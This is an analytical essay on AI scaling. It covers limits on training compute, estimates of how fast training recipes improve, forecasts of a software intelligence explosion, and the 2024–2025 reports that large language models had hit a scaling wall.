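Training time will probably stop growing first. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start early with today's chips and recipe, or wait for better ones. If these improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length d delivers effective compute in proportion to d·e^(-rd), which is greatest when d = 1/r. With chip performance per dollar growing 1.49-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, the best length is eight months. Epoch AI uses its own model to estimate a limit of about nine months, and expects developers to reach it around 2027. Once training time stops growing, compute would grow about 3.7-fold a year instead of fivefold if the other two terms kept growing as before. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

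Using more chips takes more electricity, and the power each chip draws also rises by a few percent a year. Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI project that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest known data centre in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Meta plans a site equivalent to 3.7 million by January 2028. The capacity of the largest single site would then grow a little over twofold a year, so for training compute to grow fivefold a year, developers would have to use a larger share of each site or spread their runs over several.

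Money is the hardest limit. The largest cloud companies will invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a forecast of over $1 trillion for 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why the leading developers have been able to grow faster than the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can still take a larger share. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five.

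After that, they could grow only as fast as the total. If training compute grew fourfold a year while chips improved 1.49-fold, investment would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $140 trillion in 2032, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, the trend has to slow before then.

### Progress on a flat budget

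Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that scaling can continue only if developers keep finding ways to get more computation from the same resources. Lu interprets the C in a scaling law as "logical compute", the work that a plain version of the model would require, regardless of how the hardware carries it out. The energy needed is C/E, where E is the amount of logical compute per joule. If E doubles β times a year and the yearly energy budget is constant, the compute accumulated after t years is

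C(t) = C₀·(1 + (2^(βt) - 1)/(β·ln 2))

Without any doublings, this becomes C₀·(1 + t). Under a power law, each further C₀ of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

The conclusion depends on the assumption of a constant budget. Since 2020, rising spending has supplied about three-quarters of the growth in training compute, and developers could have made a good deal of progress without efficiency gains, though at a much higher price. Lu acknowledges that larger clusters and power budgets can contribute. Given the limits on investment, though, the assumption probably fits the 2030s better than the past decade.

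Lu's formula also adds up the compute of all years, as if developers kept extending one training run. When they instead train a new model from scratch, as they usually do, a run in year t uses only C₀·2^(βt) of compute. Without doublings, each year's run would use the same compute and the loss would not fall at all, which strengthens Lu's point.

The Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 can be used to calculate how much a dated trend would slow. With this exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute. The table shows how many years halving the loss would take if chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year. The last column adds the threefold yearly improvement in recipes from the earlier worked example.

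| Growth in spending per run | Years to halve the reducible loss, recipe frozen | Years, with recipes improving |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold a year | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2-fold a year | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| None | 11.3 | 3.0 |

If spending stopped growing, the frontier would take nearly twice as long to halve its reducible loss, even if recipes kept improving at the same pace. Every fixed-recipe scaling curve would still be correct. But someone who saw only the chart of frontier progress by date might conclude that scaling had stopped working, and someone who had extended the earlier trend would expect new abilities too early.

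The 3.0-year figure may be too optimistic, because developers find better recipes partly by running expensive experiments. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an analyst says the big companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" for this purpose. A flat budget would restrict those experiments as well as the final training runs.

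## Measuring how fast training recipes improve

The evidence is rather weak that training recipes become about three times as efficient every year, as forecasters often assume. Researchers can't measure this rate from a chart of frontier models, because developers increase their compute and change their recipes at the same time. To separate the two effects, some researchers fit a statistical model to many published results, while others retrain old recipes and compare them with new ones. Their estimates range from about 1.6-fold to threefold a year, and much of the difference comes from the scale at which they make the comparison.

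### A scaling law with a date in it

The historical baseline comes from the statistical model of Ho and colleagues. They fitted it to the losses that about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 had reached on three standard collections of text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank). The formula is Chinchilla's with the publication year Y added:

L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(-p(Y - Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(-q(Y - Y₀))

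N is again the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and Y₀ a reference year. If p and q are zero, this is the ordinary scaling law. If q is positive, later models need fewer tokens to reach the same loss, and D tokens in year Y have the same effect as D·e^((q/β)(Y - Y₀)) tokens in year Y₀. This effective quantity of data doubles every (β/q)·ln 2 years, and the effective number of parameters doubles every (α/p)·ln 2 years. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates. If effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every 8.

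Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula and tested how well each one predicted models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 6.1 months. Pooling all the versions gave 7.5 months. In round numbers, the halving time is 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold gain a year. The 90% confidence interval is 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold down to 1.5-fold a year. Their March 2024 preprint gave a narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

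From 2014 to 2023, the central rate compounds to a 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Training compute grew about a million-fold in the same period, and the researchers attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to compute. They warn against taking the 22,000 literally, because they did not observe a gain of even 10,000-fold anywhere in their data and suspect that some innovations help only at large scale.

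The two exponential terms capture the effects of everything that changed over time apart from N and D. This includes new architectures and optimisers, cleaner training text, and changes in how researchers split text into tokens or score their models. The formula cannot distinguish cleaner text from better use of the same text. Because newer models also tended to be larger, the data contain few cases that help separate the effect of date from that of scale.

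The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good recipes in any given year. Anson Ho, the study's first author, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues, in a critique Ho takes very seriously, that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

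Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) uses a thought experiment to show what happens when an innovation helps more at larger scale. Suppose developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change nothing but scale until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as the models get bigger, the method of Ho and colleagues would show another tenfold gain in efficiency, or nearly 40% a year, even though nobody had improved a recipe since 2018.

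### Retraining the old recipes

In experiments published in November 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, in which a researcher replaces one component of a modern recipe with an older version, trains the model again and measures how much more compute it needs. The components included the activation function, the encoding of word positions and the learning-rate schedule. Together, these changes explained less than a tenfold gain at small scale. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the separate gains from the changes that turn an early transformer into a modern one multiply to 3.5-fold, but making all the changes at once gave only a 1.3-fold gain.

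The researchers then included the other gains for which they could find published estimates: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokens. Multiplied by the transformer's 7.9-fold advantage over the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP, these give a factor of 76, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

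Most of that factor comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at several scales and found that the transformer had a larger exponent, while modern and early transformers had almost the same exponent. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large budget for 2023, gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early transformers.

Correcting Kaplan's rule for dividing compute between model size and data adds 3.7. This gain also depends on scale, because the old rule makes a model too large by a factor that grows with the compute budget. Forethought estimates that the two rules perform about equally at 10^20 FLOP. The remaining innovations contribute only 2.6.

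These factors multiply to about 3,400. The revised paper reports a total of 3,360, while the conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues reports 6,930. In both versions, scale-dependent improvements make up close to 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

The finding that transformers scale better than LSTMs seems much safer than either total. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the figure for 2023 relies on extrapolating over five powers of ten, which Epoch AI calls heroic. Over that range, the transformer's advantage increases tenfold if it grows as C^0.2 and 32-fold if it grows as C^0.3, so a small error in the measured exponents could easily halve or double the total. The researchers also could not tune their LSTMs as thoroughly as the field has tuned transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might have scaled better.

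Measured algorithmic progress depends on the reference recipe as much as on the scale. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each with more compute than the last, without changing anything else. The algorithmic efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two when measured against ordinary transformers. A reader who sees only the 63% therefore can't tell whether the developer has found anything new.

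Forethought uses the earlier version of the paper to separate out the effect of scale. Algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold as training compute grew along its historical path, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought spreads these gains over 2017 to 2025 and gets doubling times of about 7 and 13 months. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a blog post about the same research, Gundlach instead assigns the 155-fold gain to 2012 to 2023, which makes the doubling time 18 months. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to transformers, so recipes at 10^18 FLOP have improved much more slowly since that switch.

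Scale-dependence may be even stronger than these figures suggest. Gundlach and colleagues treat the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant factor of two, but Forethought cites one study that found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain increases with compute.

### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on datasets. Patel and Han filled some of this gap in September 2026 with their combinations of each year's model recipe and text. The model recipes run from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025. The earliest text is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The latest comes from collections such as UltraFineWeb, whose makers scraped far more of the web and trained a classifier to select text that improves a model.

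Losses are hard to compare in such an experiment because a model does better on text that resembles its training data. Patel and Han therefore scored their models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks with mostly multiple-choice questions. These scores are noisier than losses, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random seeds.

At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two kinds of improvement hardly depended on each other, since adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the factors multiply, recipes as a whole became 44 times as efficient over the six years, improving by a factor of about 1.9 each year.

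The figure for models amounts to 24% a year. This agrees quite well with Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, which imply a 2.85-fold gain from 2019 to 2023, or 30% a year.

The figure for data is harder to apply to the frontier, because Grok 4 used about 50 million times as much compute as these models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity, so every bad page it learns from hurts its performance. A large model has capacity to spare, and it needs so much text that a developer who filtered aggressively would have to train on the remainder dozens of times. Forethought mentions a paper that finds that filtering helps less as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

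Their experiment probably also underestimates the contribution of work on models. Patel and Han think this work mainly made large runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable or fitting the network into memory. A technique that prevents a crash at 10^25 FLOP may show no benefit at 10^19.

The measured rate of improvement also depends on the choice of test. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach discusses a modern copy of GPT-2 that matched the original's score on the HellaSwag benchmark after training on about a tenth as many tokens. Some of that gain may come from the newer text resembling the benchmark, and some from OpenAI having trained the original on the same small dataset many times. Gundlach guesses that cleaner text alone, with the quantity of data held fixed, contributed a factor of two to four.

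### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun has produced a third kind of curve. Contestants train a language model of about 124 million parameters on eight H100 chips until its loss on held-out web text reaches 3.28, and the fastest run holds the record. The model size, data, hardware and target loss are fixed, but the rest of the recipe may change. A plot of record times against dates therefore shows how algorithmic efficiency improves at one small scale, without any growth in compute.

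METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, the record training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a later count of 82 records and a 33-fold speedup. Gundlach estimates that nearly all of the gain came from doing fewer operations and a factor of 1.1 from doing them faster, so training time is a good substitute for FLOP.

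The 31-fold gain in 22 months, equivalent to halving the required compute every 4.4 months, was this fast partly because the competition started from code that imitated GPT-2, a model from 2019. Contestants could catch up quickly by borrowing what others had invented since, and METR found that most of the first 20 records used such borrowed ideas. Over the whole competition, ideas imported from papers and software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas 3.0, and new inventions only 1.6. Gundlach therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives a 1.6-fold gain per year. A rough allowance for better data raises this to 2.2-fold.

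Some of the inventions have worked at much larger scale. The best known is the optimiser Muon, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted. Other tricks probably work only for tiny models, as Keller Jordan, the competition's founder, has said of some of them. The record also omits failures. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and METR roughly estimates that each 1% of speedup took 16 hours of human work.

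The table sets the estimates side by side. The yearly rates follow from the total gain and the period.

| Source | Compute at which the gain applies | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Growing with the frontier | 2014–2023 | 22,000 | 3.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, revised | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, by extrapolation | 2012–2023 | 3,360 | 2.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, compute frozen | 10^18 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 155 | 1.6 |
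| Patel and Han | 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 44 | 1.9 |
| NanoGPT speedrun | One small model | 2019–2026 | About 30 | 1.6 |

The rates at small, fixed scales are clearly lower than those that include the growth of compute. Patel and Han's rate includes gains from better data, which the speedrun excludes. Their model recipes alone improved only about 1.2-fold a year. None of these studies covers reinforcement learning. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

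### Recipes at constant compute

These differences matter most for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development. If AI systems did all the research on training recipes, each better recipe would give developers better or cheaper automated researchers, which would find the next improvement sooner. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion if progress keeps accelerating without additional hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates such a process with compute held constant.

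In many of these models the outcome depends on one ratio:

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If r is above 1, doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency. This gain is more than enough to supply the next doubling of effort, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each round of progress yields less than the next one requires, and progress slows down. Forecasters estimate r from the past, when training compute was growing fast.

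Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how this can mislead. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one with a new recipe and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to its scaling curve, the 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model. The efficiency gain is therefore 10^26/(3 × 10^25), or about 3.3.

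The company could also use the 2026 recipe to train a smaller model with 10^25 FLOP, the amount it used the year before. The old recipe would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match this model, so the gain at the old scale is only 2.5×.

Both figures are correct and consistent with the same overall advance. Measured in FLOP of the 2025 recipe, the company's effective compute rose tenfold in a year. If compute increases first, it contributes a factor of 3 and the recipe change a factor of 3.3. If the recipe changes first, it contributes a factor of 2.5 and the compute increase a factor of 4, because tripling compute with the new recipe achieves as much as quadrupling it with the old one. If both recipes have the same floor, the new recipe's exponent must be ln 4/ln 3 times the old one, or about 26% larger.

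With constant hardware, the company would stay at 10^25 FLOP and gain only 2.5-fold from the new recipe. Forecasts of a software explosion should therefore use 2.5. Using 3.3 instead overstates the growth rate of efficiency, and therefore r, by about 30% (the ratio of ln 3.3 to ln 2.5). Correcting this would lower an r estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9 and change the forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

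Davidson still thinks the correction is small in practice, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. The older recipe in each comparison also contains the techniques discovered before it, so an old technique that becomes more valuable at larger scale improves both recipes. If the company in the example made three comparisons a year, with compute and the exponent rising in equal steps, each would overstate the gain by about 3%. That adds up to 9% over the year, compared with 33% for the single yearly comparison.

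This is a reasonable argument about companies' internal figures, although Davidson is guessing how the companies calculate them. It does not help forecasters who take their growth rate from public studies covering a decade. Those forecasters also cannot simply substitute the 155-fold gain at 10^18 FLOP, because a software explosion would start from the compute available at the time, and Grok 4 alone used 500 million times 10^18 FLOP.

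Ho expects a larger effect and now considers a software explosion less likely, because existing forecasts attribute progress to research when part of it came from scaling up training compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes another problem, which more frequent measurements would not solve. A team at the University of Chicago reviewed past innovations and found that developers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important ones. Automated researchers with little compute for experiments might therefore overlook the best ideas. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) also discusses this difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues think it possible that some techniques make small models worse and large ones better.

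One reply, suggested by Forethought, is that each new level of compute may make new improvements available, so an explosion that began at a much larger scale could find many that are useless today. Another is that better data may be easier to find than better architectures. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that much past progress in data looks like something automated researchers could achieve by trying many datasets. But if the benefits of filtering really shrink with scale, testing datasets on small models could be misleading too.

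The most recent estimate of r is very close to the threshold of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of tasks, only some of which AI can do. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can do and also take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Each condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. The central estimate is 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for taking over tasks. Progress accelerated in 49% of the simulations.

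Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates produced an explosion, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. If historical rates were inflated as much as in Davidson's yearly comparison, the central estimate would fall from 1.07 to 0.81, or to 0.99 with three comparisons a year. Even the smaller correction would move the estimate below 1, though the interval around it is far wider than either correction. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it does not include the obstacle that the Chicago team describes.

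AI companies have the data that could narrow these estimates, and Davidson wants them to publish it. For each new recipe, outsiders would need to know how well it performs with the previous year's compute. Companies that fit a scaling curve before every large run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, can probably work this out from runs they have already done.

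## The reports of a scaling wall in 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the newest large language models were improving less than their developers had hoped. Many people summed this up by saying AI had hit a wall, and some said so again when OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. They meant different things. Some meant that pretraining loss had stopped following its scaling curve. Others thought loss still followed the curve but the gains were no longer worth the price, and others thought developers were running out of suitable text. Some expected AI progress as a whole to stall. The claim about price held up fairly well, but the prediction of a general stall was wrong.

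### From Orion to GPT-5

The Information, a technology news site, published the first report on 9 November 2024, about OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion. According to its main finding, quoted in the Obsolete Newsletter, employees who had used or tested Orion said it was better than earlier models, but the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion might not be better at coding, and it might cost more to run. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to expect a significantly better model.

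The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". In *CONFIRMED*, he treated the report as proof that scaling was running out and added that the financial bubble around AI might burst quickly.

Two days after the first report, Hu and Tong (2024) reported in the Reuters story *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* that Ilya Sutskever thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He was a more surprising source because he had co-founded OpenAI and was among the best-known early advocates of scaling. The Obsolete Newsletter points out that he also had an interest in the matter, because his new company had far less money than its competitors.

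NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, a reprint of a Bloomberg story from 13 November, extended the reports to other companies. It said that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus did better than its predecessor, but not by as much as it should have given its size and cost. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said on a podcast that week that scaling laws were only empirical regularities, but that he would bet on them continuing.

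Altman replied on 14 November by posting "there is no wall". *AI Quotation of the Year* (O'Toole, 2024) takes this to mean that AI systems would keep advancing towards superhuman abilities. If so, Altman and Marcus were partly addressing different questions, since a company can improve its systems by other means after larger pretraining runs yield disappointing gains. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this distinction in a passage that Willison (2024) quotes. He wrote that the wall was real "in a very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but that the claim was false in a larger sense because developers could now also scale the compute a model uses while answering.

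In February 2025 Altman announced that Orion would be released as GPT-4.5, and at its launch he warned that it "won't crush benchmarks" (Axios, *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet*, 2025). Kahn wrote in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-4.5 already lagged behind its competitors.

GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence", but Wildeford wrote in *GPT-5* that the testers he trusted most found it an incremental improvement. One of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no gain in mathematical work. According to *Notes and updates on GPT-5*, some people moved their forecasts of advanced AI further into the future, and a few talked about the end of pretraining.

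### Did the loss leave its curve?

Gwern points out in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that returns to scale have always diminished. The phrase "diminishing returns" is therefore only informative if it means models are doing worse than the known power laws predict. The reports from November 2024 could not show this, because none of them gave a loss, a compute figure or a prediction. They described the impressions of employees, who compared Orion's improvement with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

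The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a poor standard for judging GPT-4.5. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, while outsiders estimate that GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much as GPT-4. With the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154 and an unchanged recipe, the first increase removes 48% of GPT-3's reducible loss. The second removes 30% of the remainder, or 16% of GPT-3's reducible loss, so the predicted improvement is about a third as large as the first.

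*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* reports that Orion was already about as good as GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, which may explain why some people at OpenAI expected more. But the rest of the run only quadruples the compute, which lowers the reducible loss by roughly 19% at the same exponent. The falling learning rate near the end of a run brings some further improvement, but hardly enough to match the jump to GPT-4.

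OpenAI maintained that GPT-4.5 performed as expected. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the company had projected the model's performance from all its earlier models and was "seeing the same returns". Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* collects remarks from an April 2025 talk in which the staff who trained the model described predictable test loss as a defining feature of the GPT series. Chen had a reason to defend an expensive product, and OpenAI published no projection that outsiders could compare with the result.

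*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, provides an outside check. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, within eight months of 2024. Assuming that Meta's recipe changed little in that time, tmychow fitted the models' benchmark scores against pretraining compute and extended the fit to GPT-4.5, whose scores were on or above the line. This is some evidence that the scaling curve had not broken, but the fit applies one company's recipe to another company's model. Benchmark scores also depend on training after pretraining, so improvements there could hide a disappointing base model.

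The name GPT-4.5 is consistent with Orion having followed its scaling curve exactly, because OpenAI conventionally raised the version number by one for a hundredfold increase in compute, and so by half for a tenfold increase. Marcus, however, argued in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* that OpenAI would have called the model GPT-5 if it had met the expectations that scaling laws had raised. He was probably right that OpenAI had hoped for more, since Epoch AI also thinks the company had set out to build a GPT-5.

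The loss figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 do not show whether GPT-4.5 did worse than its scaling curve predicted, because the chart plots loss against dates and a test of the curve would need each model's compute. Raschka reads the figures as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing, which is fair for the whole series. But the loss was nearly flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so Sutskever's word "plateaued" describes OpenAI's results by date in those years quite well. Nobody has published evidence that the larger runs did worse than their curves predicted.

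### The price of the improvement

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o, the smaller model that most of OpenAI's customers were using. It also competed with o3-mini, a small model trained with reasoning reinforcement learning. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025).

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
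| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (questions in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every row. It also correctly answered 62.5% of a set of difficult factual questions, while GPT-4o answered 38.2%. But human testers comparing the two models' replies preferred GPT-4.5's in only 57% to 63% of cases. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which Lockwood calculates as 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. According to tmychow, o3-mini was about 50 times cheaper than GPT-4.5 and much better at mathematics. A month and a half after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers.

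Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains the economics with rough numbers. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much on compute for pretraining as for later stages, for example $200 million and $2 million. With the new reasoning techniques, a developer could get the same performance from a $20 million base model while still spending $2 million on later stages. This tenfold saving is an estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. If it is roughly right, a company would have gained more by spending its next dollar on later stages than on a larger pretraining run.

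This is the best-supported version of the wall claim, but it concerns the relative costs of pretraining and later training stages, which can change without any change in the scaling curve. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing the compute for later stages tenfold every four months. At that rate, later-stage compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months. Tripling later-stage compute would then cost about as much as tripling pretraining compute, so it would no longer be the cheaper option. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs. OpenAI's base models started to improve much faster in early 2026, so the unattractive returns of the GPT-4.5 period were not permanent. OpenAI's chart does not show what those later gains cost.

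### The supply of text

In December 2024, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Sutskever said that the industry had reached "peak data". According to an account in The Verge that Low (2024) reposted, he compared text to oil, because there is only one internet and developers had used most of it. Bloomberg's sources had similarly blamed Orion's poor coding partly on a shortage of code to train on. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that OpenAI had trained Orion partly on text written by GPT-4 and o1, its first reasoning model. One employee feared that the new model would come to resemble the old ones.

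The Chinchilla formula shows roughly how such a shortage would affect a developer. According to reports that tmychow cites, GPT-4 had 280 billion active parameters (the ones it used for each token) and OpenAI trained it on 13 trillion tokens. For a model of that size trained on that much data, the formula gives a penalty of 0.052 for finite size and 0.087 for finite data. These numbers are only illustrative, because the formula was not made for models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

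With ten times the compute and plenty of text, the developer would make both the model and the data 3.2 times larger, using about 41 trillion tokens, and lower the loss by 0.041. Without new text, the developer could put all the extra compute into a larger model and still lower the loss by 0.028. A further tenfold increase in compute would lower it by 0.029 with new text but only 0.013 without. No increase in model size could remove the 0.087 of loss due to limited data. A shortage of text therefore makes each increase in compute less useful than the last, but the gains do not stop suddenly.

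OpenAI's staff described something like the beginning of this situation in the April 2025 talk. One of them said that compute had been the main limit up to GPT-4, but that some kinds of data had become the limit for GPT-4.5. The speaker expected researchers to respond by combining many small gains in data efficiency, of 10% or 20% each, and thought it foolish to predict walls.

Sutskever also told the NeurIPS audience that existing data could take AI further and that the shortage would force developers to change how they train models. Later events support both predictions. Developers turned to more selective filtering, synthetic text and reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's base models were still improving in late 2026. The stronger claim, that running out of easily available text would stop pretraining, turned out to be wrong.

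### The pessimist's reading of the curve

A scaling curve can continue perfectly and still be bad news. The philosopher Toby Ord argues this in *The Scaling Paradox*, which Forethought published in January 2025. Ord takes OpenAI's 2020 law, where loss falls as compute to the power -0.050, and defines accuracy, q, as the reciprocal of loss. Accuracy then grows as C^0.050, so the compute required for a given accuracy is

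C = k·q^20

The corresponding powers are about 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists usually consider a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3. Ord sees the laws as evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

Reasoning models also have this problem. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 showed its accuracy on a mathematics competition rising in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, both in training and in answering. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying the compute by the same factor. This exponential growth in compute is even worse than growth as the 20th power.

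Ord then considers better algorithms. If they make training three times as efficient every year, they divide k by three each year but leave the power of 20 unchanged. If compute also grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Accuracy then doubles in 5.6 years, by which time a training run uses 2,300 times as much compute as at the start. With growing compute alone, doubling accuracy would take ten years.

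The outlook seems this bleak partly because of how accuracy is measured. Ord thinks the Chinchilla results make it worse, because their line bends on a logarithmic chart. But an irreducible part of the loss would produce such a bend even if the rest followed a perfect power law. If accuracy means the reciprocal of the reducible loss, the Chinchilla exponent implies that the required compute grows as the 6.5th power of accuracy instead of the 20th, which is still steep. A small gain may also have large practical value, as it did for Magic's largest model in competition mathematics. Ord accepts that real-world benefits may grow much faster than the technical measures.

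In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker reaches a similar conclusion by comparing finished models. She notes that models with 8 billion parameters, such as Llama-3 8B and Aya 23 8B, outperform Falcon 180B and BLOOM 176B. She attributes much of the progress to techniques that need little training compute, such as training on examples of instructions, learning from a larger model's outputs, and letting a model look up documents. Scaling laws reliably predict only the pretraining loss, and many abilities improve irregularly with scale. Hooker also thinks the belief in scale has damaged research by marginalizing universities and encouraging companies to stop publishing.

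These comparisons show that parameter counts are a bad guide to ability, but they don't show that scale had stopped helping. The smaller models are newer, so their recipes differ, and developers trained them on far more text. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama-3 8B, while BLOOM's developers used about 0.37 trillion. At six operations per parameter per token, Llama-3 8B took nearly twice as much compute to train as BLOOM. Hooker's point about prediction is stronger, and OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 supports it.

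### Why the frontier kept moving

Ord's argument describes progress per unit of resources. The pace of the frontier also depends on how quickly developers add resources and change recipes. Ord agrees that progress over time has been impressive. A company that raises its effective compute twelvefold every year can move quickly along a very flat curve as long as it can pay.

New recipes can also do more than Ord allows, since the switch from LSTMs to transformers improved the scaling exponent. Later changes to the transformer hardly affected it, which partly supports Ord. He expects a jump in abilities if somebody finds a method with much better returns to scale. Marcus reports in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Altman said in 2026 that he would bet on another architecture bringing as big a gain as transformers did over LSTMs.

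The frontier kept moving in 2024 and 2025 mostly because of a new stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

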